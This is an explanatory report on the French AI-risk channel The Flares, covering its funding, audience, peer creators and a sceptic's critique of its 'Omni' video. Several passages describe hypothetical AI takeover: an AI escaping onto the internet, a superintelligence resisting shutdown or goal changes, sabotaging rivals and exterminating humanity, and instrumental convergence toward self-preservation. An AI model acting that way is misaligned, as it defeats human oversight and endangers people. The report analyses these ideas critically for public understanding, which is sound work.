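# Gaëtan Selle and The Flares: explaining AI risk to French speakers, and how it has been received

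## What The Flares makes, who pays for it and how many people watch

The Flares is a French non-profit organisation that makes videos and podcasts about the future of humanity for a general audience. Gaëtan Selle, a French-Australian filmmaker, co-founded it and does most of the work on its YouTube channel. By spring 2026, after roughly eight years, the channel had nearly 80,000 subscribers and about 8 million views. For most of that time, it covered space, sustainability, life extension and artificial intelligence. In 2026 it turned mainly to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm.

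Selle came to the subject through cinema. He comes from Franche-Comté, in eastern France, and decided to make films at the age of ten after seeing *The Matrix*, according to IMDb's *Gaetan Selle*. He moved to London in 2014, to New Zealand in 2016 and later to Australia. On his Effective Altruism Forum page, he lists short films, documentaries, music videos and commercials, with more than 10 awards and 80 nominations at festivals. His film experience shows in the videos. In *L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime*, a critic on the French free-software site LinuxFr rejected the thesis of a Flares video about AI and extinction but called the video very well made.

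The Flares is run by its two founders and has no other salaried staff. In a spring 2026 funding request on Manifund, a website where donors pledge money to projects, Selle wrote that he handles the channel's editorial direction, research, scripts, guests, filming and editing. The other founder looks after the newsletter, the website and the remaining systems. Selle did not name this person, but it is very probably Marc M. Durand, whom IMDb lists as Selle's partner in Enora Studio, an independent film studio associated with The Flares.

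Selle belongs to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of its members also hold longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, largely because far more people may live in the future than are alive today. Longtermists therefore care a great deal about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Many of them think the largest such risk this century comes from superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Whether a superintelligence would be dangerous depends heavily on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. A very capable system with slightly wrong goals could do much more damage than a weak one, and people might be unable to correct it.

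### From science fiction to AI safety

The Flares began as a group attached to Enora Studio that produced science fiction, short stories and articles alongside its YouTube videos and podcasts, according to its IMDb biography. Its first substantial outside money was for non-fiction. In December 2021, Selle won support for three animated films on longtermism from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Gaëtan Selle videos about longtermism* puts the contract at $50,000, or nearly $17,000 a film.

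Selle wrote and produced the three films, which are animated in a flat 2D style. He worked with an illustrator who also did the animation, a composer who also did the sound design, and a voice-over artist. The work took about a year, and he presented the finished series in February 2023. The films are in French with optional English captions. Open Philanthropy's purpose was broader than AI, since it wanted outreach projects that would enlarge the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future. The contract was also part of an effort to produce effective altruist material in major languages other than English.

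As a director, Selle had already dealt with AI in *Escape Experiment*, a short film he shot in 2023 on a crowdfunded budget of around $3,000. In the film, an AI tries to escape onto the internet one night while its programmer and a janitor stand in the way. The plot draws on the AI-box experiment of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which one person plays an AI locked in a computer and tries to talk another, who plays its gatekeeper, into letting it out. Selle conceded that some viewers might find the scenario far-fetched or dated, but believed it still illustrated how a clever system might exploit human weakness.

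The podcast, meanwhile, continued to cover its earlier range of subjects well into 2025. PodcastAI's *The Flares* lists five episodes between 12 April and 17 May, each lasting 60 to 100 minutes. One was about cultured meat, and two were about trying to escape death by freezing the body or preserving the brain. In another, the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg discussed superintelligence, the far future and an economy without scarcity. In the remaining episode, the French doctor and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre discussed the futures of artificial and human intelligence.

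Selle's descriptions of himself changed along with the programme. On an older Manifund account, he calls himself a producer who raises awareness of longtermism, existential risks and "existential hopes". By December 2026, the first line of his Manifund profile mentioned only raising awareness of the risks of AI, though the profile still brought up longtermism and humanity's long-term trajectory further down. A longtermist who expects superintelligence soon has an obvious reason for this change of emphasis, since they would think the far future depends on what happens in the next few years.

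### Essays and interviews

The channel mainly publishes video essays and interviews. Each video essay argues or explains a point, and Selle researches, writes, presents and edits it himself. The interviews, which also go out as podcast episodes, run much longer and take less work per minute. Some are with French speakers. Others are with English-speaking experts, and Selle subtitles these in French. In the programme's earlier years, his English-speaking guests included Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher.

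The guests Selle named in his 2026 request all work on AI safety. Malo Bourgon is chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000. MIRI's research helped establish alignment as a field, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon*. David Krueger is a professor of AI who founded a non-profit called Evitable. In For Humanity's podcast episode *We’re Racing Toward AI We Can’t Control*, he argued that less than five years remain to change course, and that AI is a problem of governance and public awareness as well as a technical one. Max Winga works for ControlAI, a campaign group. All three want much tighter limits on the race to superintelligence. But Selle was writing for donors who care about AI safety, and he added "and others", so his full guest list may be more varied than these names suggest.

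In the essays, Selle also directs worried viewers to Pause IA, a French campaign group whose website helps them write to their elected representatives.

### The video on the METR graph

The biggest recent success Selle reports is a video about a single chart. The video had about 104,000 views in spring 2026 and was still gaining more. The chart comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 paper by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI models can do. English-language podcasts had already spent hours discussing the chart.

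METR times how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, then gives AI models the same tasks and records which ones they complete. Models tend to complete the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to how long a task takes people. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date to show how fast horizons are growing.

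The time horizons of the best AI models climb exponentially. *The most important graph in AI right now*, a 2025 interview with METR's chief executive Beth Barnes, gives a horizon of about an hour, up from 30 minutes seven months earlier and 15 minutes seven months before that. If *H* is the horizon today and *d* the doubling time in months, the trend predicts a horizon of *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. With a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of an hour in March 2025 would have grown to a little under three hours by January 2026. That month, AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, discussed a figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

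The chart is easy to misread. Its vertical axis shows how long tasks take humans, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in far less time. It is also unreliable on tasks of that length, since by definition it fails half the time. AI-Radar's *A viral and controversial graph* adds that the chart mostly covers coding and does not measure AI ability in a broad sense.

The chart also has a gap that matters for a channel about existential risk, because it shows capability and contains nothing on alignment. Someone who accepts every point on it still needs a separate argument to conclude that more capable systems will pursue goals their designers did not intend, or that people will lose control of them. The chart can make the question urgent by weakening the assumption that such systems are many decades away. On that narrower point, a November 2026 report from METR supports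 Selle's choice of subject. METR reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### Output and audience

Selle produced one video essay and around ten podcast episodes in all of 2025, when he had very little time for the channel. Between January and spring 2026 he produced five of each. He concludes that money gives him time to make more videos. His output strongly supports this, since he made five times as many essays, which take the most work, in about a third of the time.

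The effect on the audience is less clear. Selle reports that the channel had begun to grow again, with nearly 2,000 new subscribers in two to three months. That is about its long-term average, since 80,000 subscribers in eight years works out to a little over 800 a month. The burst of work therefore seems to have returned The Flares to its usual growth rate after a slow period. It may do more with time, because people keep watching old videos and YouTube tends to favour channels that publish regularly.

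The METR video did somewhat better. It has more views than the channel has subscribers, which suggests that YouTube showed it to many people who did not follow The Flares. The LinuxFr critic found the channel this way, when YouTube suggested a video by makers the critic had never heard of. Several older videos have also passed 100,000 views. But views are a limited measure of audience, because one person can account for several, and a viewer who leaves after a minute may count the same as one who stays to the end. Selle gave no watch times in his request, so nobody can calculate the channel's cost per viewer-minute (one minute of video watched by one person).

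### The money

The Flares has relied on its founders' unpaid work for most of its existence. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave Selle $6,000 to fund about one day of work a week for six months, or some $230 a day. The channel has millions of lifetime views, but small donations and YouTube revenue together brought in about $500 in the year before the grant, so its output depends on institutional funding.

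The institutions that have paid The Flares share its outlook. The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator, a programme for creators who cover AI risk, describes AI companies as "recklessly racing" and seeks people who can explain problems such as misaligned goals to their followers. Selle does not say whether his grant came through this programme. Nothing suggests that the institute dictates what he makes, and he held these views long before it paid him. But the channel has no comparable income from anyone indifferent to reducing AI risk.

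Selle also had support from the Frame Fellowship, a residential programme in San Francisco for people who make content about AI safety. He was one of 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants for its first round, which ran from January to March 2026. The call for applications, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered eight weeks with flights, housing, meals and a stipend. Fellows also got production resources, a shared workspace and sessions with established creators such as Rob Miles, a British YouTuber who explains alignment. The organisers estimated that the fellows made over 260 pieces of content during the programme and drew more than 7 million views. Most of these pieces were clearly not long French video essays. According to *Meet the Fellows*, a second round of 14 fellows ran for ten weeks from September to November 2026.

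The fellowship makes Selle's before-and-after comparison harder to interpret. For two of the productive months in early 2026, he had a full-time place in a programme designed to help creators be productive, with mentors, a studio and no rent to pay. He might not keep up that pace in a year of working alone in Australia.

He asked donors on Manifund for $60,000 to fund that year of full-time work. Most of it was for pay, and the rest was for software, hosting, transcription, subtitles and graphics. Including these production costs, the request comes to about $230 per working day, the same rate as the Future of Life Institute's grant. In return he offered podcast episodes and at least two video essays a month, more than he made even during the fellowship. He wrote that without the money he would most likely return to the part-time model of 2025.

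Manifund holds pledges and returns them if a project misses its minimum goal. The request was still open for pledges in late April 2026, and it is unclear whether it succeeded. In December 2026 Selle's profile mentioned the Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving and the Frame Fellowship but no grant from Manifund's donors. This suggests the request may have failed, though the profile may not list all his funding.

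According to the same profile, Selle is developing his first feature film, about a superintelligent AI, and is looking for funders, producers and collaborators.

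## The case for explaining AI risk in French, and who else does it

Selle told Manifund's donors that very few established creators explain the risks of advanced AI in French both seriously and accessibly. He added that Europe plays a major role in regulating AI, so a better-informed French-speaking public could matter well beyond France. Worried viewers can also use Pause IA's tools to write to politicians. Selle hopes to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as reasonable.

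The strongest argument for explaining AI risk in French is that one more video does more good in French than in English. English speakers who are curious about alignment can already choose between Rob Miles and several others, while people who only speak French depend on whoever explains the subject in their language. Jérémy Perret, who writes and speaks about alignment in France, wants to make more French content for this reason. He also argued in 2025 that the general public could now follow some of the safety findings in system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models. Most of those reports are in English, so someone explaining AI risk in French has more to pass on than when the risks were mainly theoretical.

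### Europe and French opinion

The law supports the claim about Europe. The EU's AI Act binds companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. CeSIA (the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, or French Centre for AI Safety), a Paris organisation founded in March 2024, set out the EU's powers over these companies in *Attachez vos ceintures* in July 2026. The EU can demand documentation, have models evaluated, impose corrective measures and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. CeSIA doubts that the EU will use these powers, and wrote to the president of the European Commission the same month, with six other European organisations, to press for their use.

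French politicians have more say over the rules themselves than over how the Commission enforces them. In its launch announcement, CeSIA noted that France had expressed significant reservations about the AI Act during the negotiations. In 2026 France also backed a regulation that delays the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by nearly two years. A letter from a worried French viewer is worth sending because it goes to politicians whose government has favoured lighter rules, though it can do much less to make the Commission impose fines.

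Many French people are already worried about AI. In a survey by the pollster OpinionWay, which CeSIA commissioned and published in May 2026, only 8% of respondents wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe. According to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it for a time, and 75% feared losing control of certain AI systems. CeSIA has a stake in these results, but support for acceleration would still be low after a generous allowance for slanted wording. The poll complicates Selle's case, though, because if three quarters of the French already fear a loss of control, they don't need more alarm. They may still lack an understanding of how it could happen, or a reason to act on the fear, and long video essays with a call to action are better suited to providing these than to raising alarm.

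### Other creators in French

Like Selle, the creator of the science channel Chez Anatole says that French material is scarce, writing in *Science YouTuber (40k+ subscribers) making AI safety accessible in French* that there is "little to none in French". Chez Anatole has over 40,000 subscribers, about half as many as The Flares, and now focuses mainly on AI safety. But both creators made the claim on Manifund, where a shortage helps to attract donors, and each channel is a counterexample to the other's claim. The LinuxFr critic of The Flares had the opposite impression, and complained in *L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime* that "tant et tant de youtubeurs" (so very many YouTubers) keep making videos about the end of the world. That complaint was about apocalyptic videos in general, including those about AI.

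Several larger or longer-running creators also discuss AI, and they disagree about what matters. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who works on AI security, runs Science4All. The channel had 240,000 subscribers and 19 million views when he appeared on the podcast Le Futurologue, according to an undated listing on MyPodcastData. That is three times The Flares' following. Hoang thinks AI is dangerous, but he concentrates on harm that doesn't require superintelligence, especially from the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. He co-founded Tournesol, a participatory research project that aims to put such systems under democratic control.

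The philosopher Thibaut Giraud's channel, Monsieur Phi, is also much larger than The Flares. Giraud is interested in what language models can do and whether they understand anything, and he rejects the idea that they merely parrot their training data. His work is relevant to AI risk mainly because it makes the systems harder to dismiss as trivial.

Le Futurologue, run by Shaïman Thürler, covers subjects closer to Selle's. Its episodes have discussed existential risk, alignment and Pause IA's demands, as well as deepfakes and people's attachment to machines. In a question-and-answer episode, Thürler addressed a complaint that he dwells too much on AI's dangers and neglects its potential. CeSIA lists him as a collaborator.

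For two others, AI is one subject among many. Julien Devaureix has interviewed 170 experts on subjects such as economics, ecology and war for his podcast Sismique over more than eight years. By October 2026 he had finished a months-long investigation of AI, according to AgoraVox's *Il a enquêté sur l'IA pendant des mois* (2026). Thomas Jestin's project Parlons Futur covers the future in general and has no particular mission to warn about AI. In *Conversation with Casey Handmer*, he describes its newsletter as a digest of French and English news about technology, science, economics, geopolitics and defence.

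The Flares seems to work fairly separately from these creators. None of them was a guest on PodcastAI in spring 2025, and the three guests Selle named in 2026 all work for English-speaking organisations.

Selle's premise holds only in a narrow sense. French speakers can find plenty about AI, including some about catastrophe, but few established channels regularly cover superintelligence as their main subject. This scarcity matters less if one popular video can reach more people than a specialised channel reaches in years.

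### CeSIA and the EGO video

A video on AI safety by the French YouTuber EGO drew over 4 million views in its first months, about half of what The Flares has had since it began. CeSIA had advised EGO for about 20 hours, checking facts, refining arguments and suggesting angles. In its launch announcement, CeSIA mentions a video with over 3 million views in a month, almost certainly this one, and equates those views with nearly 10% of French YouTube users. The true share must be lower, since some people watch a video twice and some French speakers live in Belgium or Quebec.

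CeSIA's advice also changed the video's tone. Its staff thought the message was becoming too "doomy/paralysing" and steered EGO away from that. They cited research on fear appeals, which suggests that people often become defensive or give up when a frightening message offers no remedy. CeSIA did not describe the changes, so it is hard to judge how large they were.

After the video came out, TF1, France's main television channel, asked CeSIA for an internal presentation, and an agency that produces television documentaries also got in touch. CeSIA cites this as evidence that a YouTube video can influence traditional media. The evidence is modest, because an internal presentation would not have reached TF1's viewers.

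CeSIA's first attempt at advising a YouTuber was much smaller. It spent about 10 hours advising IA Mania, whose earlier videos had a more accelerationist tone, favouring faster AI development. The resulting video had 25,000 views. CeSIA found this collaboration harder but was "quite satisfied" with the result. The EGO video got about 200,000 views per hour of advice, compared with 2,500 for the IA Mania video. Most of that gap surely comes from the creators' reach rather than the quality of the advice. A view on IA Mania may still matter more if its audience had mostly heard arguments for developing AI faster.

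CeSIA prefers this model because it thinks the world already has plenty of knowledge about AI risk but lacks ways to spread it. An organisation that starts its own channel needs years to build an audience, while popular creators already have one that trusts them. CeSIA also worries that good specialised material mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

CeSIA acknowledges that an adviser gives up significant control over the final message, and that a creator may simplify a contested idea until it is wrong. It expects about one video in six to fall below its standards, and admits that EGO's success may have been "an extreme feat of luck". Viewers could reasonably want to know that a campaigning organisation helped with a script. CeSIA says that creators have credited it in their video descriptions and that it works for free.

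To expand the work, CeSIA asked Manifund's donors for up to $36,000, enough to employ one person for six months. It forecast a 50% chance that about 900 hours of work would bring more than 2 million views within a year. Its first 100 hours had produced over 4 million views, so CeSIA was sensibly not counting on another success like EGO. Allowing for a small chance of a huge hit, it expected 3 to 4 million views on average, or about one cent per view. It estimated the equivalent cost for Kurzgesagt, a large animation channel that Open Philanthropy has funded, at four cents.

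The one-cent figure overstates CeSIA's cost-effectiveness because it leaves out what the YouTubers spend on making the videos and counts views that a creator might have earned without CeSIA's advice. In September 2025 a copy of CeSIA's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators* was labelled "Not funded", although one donor had offered to pay if CeSIA reopened the request.

### Building an audience or borrowing one

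By the same measure, The Flares would look expensive. Selle's $60,000 would have to bring in 6 million views in a year, three quarters of his channel's lifetime total, to match one cent per view. Matching Kurzgesagt's four cents would take 1.5 million views, or a little over 60,000 for each of the 24 essays he promised, before counting any podcasts. The METR video got more views than that, but it was his biggest recent success. In Selle's favor, his essays would not exist without him.

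He also keeps full control over what he says, and can return to a subject until his viewers understand it. EGO's viewers got one video, so those who then wanted to know how alignment research works had to look elsewhere, and a specialised French channel is a natural place to look. CeSIA's worry about reaching only people who are already convinced applies only partly to The Flares, because many of its subscribers joined when it was covering space or life extension.

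Selle attended the Frame Fellowship, whose founders chose to train people like him. According to the fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, one founder had first organised creator campaigns with other groups. One campaign reached over 2.5 million views through five creators, and the founder came away convinced that the field was short of people who could build an audience for AI safety. CeSIA had a similar success but concluded that it should find more creators to advise. The two conclusions are compatible, since a specialist trained today may in a few years be an established creator whom CeSIA would like to advise.

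### Pause IA

Pause IA, part of the international PauseAI movement, wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. It organises demonstrations and talks directly to government bodies. Its president, Maxime Fournes, has over ten years' experience in AI, according to slides by Obsant (2026).

Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause* argues that governments could enforce a pause by controlling the computing power needed to train large models, because only a few companies supply it. This answers the usual objection that nobody could enforce one. The essay names ASML as the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC as the only company able to make those chips, and Nvidia as the designer of the best AI processors. Governments could monitor the chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons. The essay also cites successful treaties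 such as the Montreal Protocol, under which emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99% since 1986.

The supply chain is a stronger argument than the ozone precedent. Industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals, and no country expected those chemicals to bring military or economic dominance. The essay also suggests that the United States, or even California, could secure a pause alone for now, since China seemed far behind. That is much less plausible now that the best Chinese models are only some months behind.

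By November 2026, Pause IA was asking both the United States and China to act. It joined a group called Stop The AI Race in organising a march in Paris for 14 November, four days before Donald Trump was due in China for a summit where he would meet Xi Jinping. According to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, the route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy and on to the Trocadéro, where the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported that the marchers wanted an international treaty to stop the AI race.

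Pause IA gives Selle's viewers a quick way to act, but only in support of a pause. CeSIA, by contrast, has campaigned for "red lines" that AI development must not cross, and has advised the French government on setting up a national body to evaluate AI. Its poll grouped people who want a pause with people who want a sharp slowdown, so support for Pause IA may be well below 42%. Viewers whom Selle persuades that superintelligence is dangerous may still prefer tougher testing to a pause, and his main call to action is less useful to them.

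## What French sceptics and accelerationists object to

Only one published critique appears to address The Flares itself. On 7 June 2026, a LinuxFr member writing as JulienG posted *L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime*, a long response to a Flares video about a superintelligence that exterminates humanity. He also commented under the video, which he says he very rarely does. Selle does not seem to have replied publicly to the post.

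Other French-speaking critics argue against the ideas the channel spreads, but no prominent one seems to have named it. Some are sceptics, who think extinction by AI is implausible or that talk of it distracts from present harms. Others are accelerationists, who want people to develop and adopt AI faster. The well-known French speakers linked to The Flares, such as Laurent Alexandre, have been guests. The blog of Paul Jorion, a Belgian anthropologist, lists an episode in which he discussed whether language models are leading to the "singularity", a hypothetical leap in AI beyond human intelligence.

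### The "Omni" video

In JulienG's account, the video depicts a single superintelligence named Omni that grows, spreads everywhere and quietly sabotages every rival. It wants only "Valia", a digital form of pleasure that could become permanent and whose composition humans do not know. Omni destroys humanity and, much later, leaves for the stars. According to the introduction, Omni has no will of its own, and its behaviour comes from a mechanism for selecting priorities. JulienG broadly accepts this as a description of how rewards shape a model, but complains that the video then treats Omni as a person with intentions.

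He praises the writing and the images, and agrees with Selle that nobody knows where AI is heading. But he thinks the video's story depends on unstated assumptions, above all that there would be only one AI. He used an AI model to proofread his post, and learned from it that an argument he had been struggling to express is called instrumental convergence.

Instrumental convergence, a thesis developed by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. An AI built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both fail if someone switched them off or gave them a new goal, and both would do better with more computing power. An AI that cares only about its goal will resist being switched off whenever resisting gives it a better chance of reaching that goal, allowing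 for the risk of being caught. This is true whatever the goal is, so the AI needs no malice. A weak AI may cooperate only because resistance would probably fail.

JulienG regrets that the video leaves this argument out, since he thinks the whole case depends on it. By his own summary, though, Omni protects its code to keep its goal and eliminates its rivals, so the story does illustrate instrumental convergence. If his summary is fair, the video gave viewers the conclusions without the reasoning that supports them, which is a weakness in an essay meant to explain the risk.

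### One AI or millions

JulienG expects there to be many different AIs. He thinks that once companies had a general intelligence, they would reduce its energy use so that it could run on robots. Different robots would need different knowledge, and each would learn from its own experience, until millions of copies of one model saw the world differently. He says that what people call "an AI" today is already usually a language model combined with ordinary software and other components, so he sees no place in it for a single will.

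Instrumental convergence implies that the first AI able to block its rivals would have a reason to do so, which could leave only one. But it would need a long lead, and the narrow gap between American and Chinese models makes that unlikely. JulienG is probably right that several powerful systems are likelier than one. That outcome is less safe for people than he implies, because AIs with different goals could compete for energy, land and chips, and humans could lose out to all of them even if none intended to harm us. Having several systems might still help if some of them sided with people, or if their conflicts exposed the danger early.

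Even a lone superintelligence would need copies of itself to survive a natural disaster or a power failure. JulienG doubts that it could keep them coordinated, and cites the CAP theorem from distributed computing. Under this theorem, when the network linking a system's machines splits in two, each half must either keep answering requests and risk contradicting the other, or stop answering until the connection returns. Engineers call the failure "split-brain" when both halves act as the main system. For Omni, JulienG writes, losing the network would be "une fragmentation de soi" (a fragmentation of self), and a backup that restarted unexpectedly might fight the original.

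He concedes that the theorem forces a compromise but does not make such a system impossible. Banks and online services make that compromise every day. The theorem is also about keeping data consistent, and copies can share a goal without having the same data, just as two ships' crews can follow the same orders after losing contact. A long separation would be harder to manage, since copies that kept learning might develop different goals. People would struggle to exploit this by cutting the networks, because their own hospitals, payments and food supplies depend on those networks.

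### Messy goals and successors

JulienG disagrees most firmly about Valia. He argues that convergence leads to extermination only if the AI's goal is both unlimited and stable. An AI with a limited goal could reach it and stop. He also points out that developers train a model rather than write its goals into code. In his view, training produces a tangle of preferences that shifts with each version, unlike Omni's single fixed desire.

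Bostrom's answer on limited goals is that an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it may keep gathering resources to check. This argument holds only if the AI maximises its chance of success, whatever the side effects. An AI that settled for "very probably done" would stop. Whether training produces the first kind of system or the second is an open question that neither Bostrom's example nor Omni's story can resolve.

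The reply on messy goals is better, and JulienG makes part of it himself. Hunger, tiredness and boredom give people conflicting goals, yet people still try to survive and get what they need to do so. He therefore accepts that a capable AI would probably preserve itself and accumulate resources. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, also warned in May 2026 that machines with their own "preservation goals" could cause human extinction within ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

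A messy set of preferences is also harder to inspect than one clear goal. The French journalist Frédéric Filloux, who spent months investigating alignment, says in the interview *L’IA peut-elle échapper à ses créateurs ?* (2026) that a model comes out of training completely uncontrolled. Engineers then correct it with thousands of chosen questions and answers, which he compares to pruning a rosebush. He says they fix the faults they notice without really understanding what happens inside the model. If he is right, the messiness that JulienG finds reassuring is a large part of the alignment problem.

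JulienG can still argue that an AI that tries to preserve itself won't necessarily exterminate people. If its goals are messy, they might include some concern for people, or conflict so much that it never pursues any of them to an extreme. Human history is only somewhat reassuring, because people also have mixed motives and often care about animals, yet they have driven many species extinct, mostly while pursuing something else.

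JulienG also sees a contradiction in how Omni improves itself. In the video, Omni blocks every change to its code to protect its goal, yet it also designs its own successors. He thinks it cannot do both, since rewriting itself would change the goal. He adds that a successor might lie to Omni, and that a botched rewrite could leave it less intelligent.

The contradiction mostly disappears once we separate ability from goals. An AI that wants Valia has good reason to build a more capable system that also wants Valia, and to resist only changes to that goal. But it would first need to know how to give a successor the right goal, which is the alignment problem that people have not solved. If the AI knew that it could not solve this problem either, it might refuse to build a successor, which could slow the rapid self-improvement that many extinction scenarios depend on. But it could still gain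 power by running more copies of itself on more chips, and AI companies would keep building new models whatever it preferred.

### Destroying the Earth before leaving it

JulienG disagrees with the video's ending and thinks an AI like Omni would leave humanity alone and head for space from the start. If Omni valued only itself, the video's ending would leave it with a ruined climate, and it would have to toughen its hardware to survive. If it wanted to expand, it would be absurd to wreck the Earth first, since it would soon have the technology to go elsewhere. Earth also has limited energy, cooling and room for computers. He admits that cooling is difficult in space, where machines can lose heat only by radiation, but expects this to limit Omni less in the long run. He acknowledges that he is speculating, and complains that the video does not present its own story as speculation.

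To reach space, however, Omni would first need mines, factories and power stations on Earth. It could also use up the Earth while expanding into space. Computers don't need the same conditions as people, since they have no use for crops or breathable air, and oxygen corrodes metal. Omni's most direct motive for killing people would be to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. That motive weakens as Omni grows stronger, because humans who cannot threaten it may not be worth killing. JulienG's quiet corner is therefore possible, but in his version people survive because the AI finds them negligible, and they would have no way to make it keep leaving them alone.

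His objections weaken Omni as a prediction more than they weaken the general concern about AI. Any story with one machine, one goal and a fixed order of events is unlikely to come true in detail. A video can legitimately use such a story to make an abstract argument easier to follow, if viewers know it is an illustration.

### Whose interests the fear serves

JulienG also faults the video for ignoring present harms. He worries that American and Chinese companies can use their AI models to observe the projects of countless organisations in real time, along with personal information on an unprecedented scale. Many French sceptics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms like these.

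Clément Pouré takes this further in *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans*, published on 1 October 2026 in NVO, the magazine of the CGT, one of France's largest trade union confederations. He writes that the idea of an AI dangerous to human existence had been back in the media since late summer. He thinks this belief lets technology giants steer democratic debate and influence the rules that govern them. He also says that research has tirelessly refuted the idea, which is too strong. Researchers have found weak points in the argument, but prominent computer scientists still disagree about its conclusion.

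In *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, the French journalist Noyon (2026) lists the harms that sceptics want discussed instead, including a financial bubble, the deskilling of work, further concentration of wealth, the material and carbon footprint of data centres, and military use of AI. Noyon also quotes the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, which argues that claims of imminent general AI help keep investment flowing. On this view, the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are a sign of nerves before a stock market flotation.

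A claim isn't false just because someone benefits from making it, and here companies have interests on both sides. According to Euronews' *Les alarmistes face aux partisans* (2026), Amodei warns that AI could wipe out humanity, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, dismisses such fears. Nvidia sells the processors AI depends on, so reassurance can be as profitable as alarm. The suspicion also fits The Flares poorly, because its main recent funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against the race between AI companies. Sceptics could still fairly object that donors who worry about extinction may draw a creator away from questions of work and wages.

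The charge of distraction is stronger when it is about limited time and attention. Selle has few working days, and time he spends on Omni is not available for surveillance or data centres. But some policies serve both causes. Independent inspection of AI companies, which Filloux wants, could uncover misuse of personal data as well as dangerous abilities.

Noyon is a sceptic, but he has begun to doubt his position. While joking with fellow sceptics about the chance that everyone would die before 2030, he wondered whether their amusement was misplaced. He recalls that many geologists were slow to accept human influence on the climate, partly because of their links to the fossil fuel industry and partly because they were trained to think in terms of long cycles and vast natural forces. His embarrassment when American developers talk of creating "dieu dans une boîte" (god in a box) might be a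 similar professional reflex. The analogy gives him a reason to re-examine the argument, but it isn't evidence that the argument is right. Climate scientists could measure the planet warming, while there is no superintelligence to observe.

He also rejects the common complaint that people who fear extinction never explain how it would happen. He says they do give examples, but most are existing dangers that AI would make worse, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. They then conclude that a superintelligence will take control, which is a different claim. He likens the first scenario to polytheism, with powerful AIs that take part in human struggles and can help, obstruct or negotiate, and the second to monotheism, with one unfathomable power above everyone. Omni plainly belongs to the second, and JulienG mainly objects that the first is more likely.

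### Yann LeCun and the academic sceptics

Yann LeCun, the most famous French sceptic, is Meta's former AI chief and shared the Turing Award with Bengio. In May 2026 he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He said a small proportion of high school students had become depressed by what they heard. *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) applies the same phrase to company bosses who exaggerate job losses. LeCun's remark about students gives creators a reason to be careful with tone, as CeSIA was when it advised EGO, but it is not evidence for or against the danger itself.

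Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reported that LeCun also told people not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". But he has a commercial interest too, since he founded AMI Labs and has argued that the industry's focus on large language models is heading for a "dead end". NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarises his alternative as systems that better understand the physical world and reason about it.

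JulienG builds on this view. He imagines an AI with mathematics beyond human understanding that still cannot handle everyday objects or make sense of chaotic human societies. AI now surpasses mathematicians on some hard problems, but JulienG allows for that, so it isn't evidence against him. Success in long practical projects, or with robots in unfamiliar places, would be better evidence. He also claims that an AI would need more than the planet's resources to model the planet perfectly, but to defeat people, it would only need to understand the world better than they do. If LeCun is right about language models but succeeds in building something better, he will have supplied the missing ability himself. His technical argument is therefore a reason to expect superintelligence later, or from a different kind of system, but it offers little assurance that it would be safe.

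Academic sceptics concentrate on the quality of the evidence. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) breaks the extinction argument into an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment. He compares each step with what happened between 2023 and 2025. This is useful, but a lack of disasters by 2025 is only weak evidence against steps that the argument places later. Those who fear extinction should say what they expect to see beforehand, because otherwise no evidence could count against their view.

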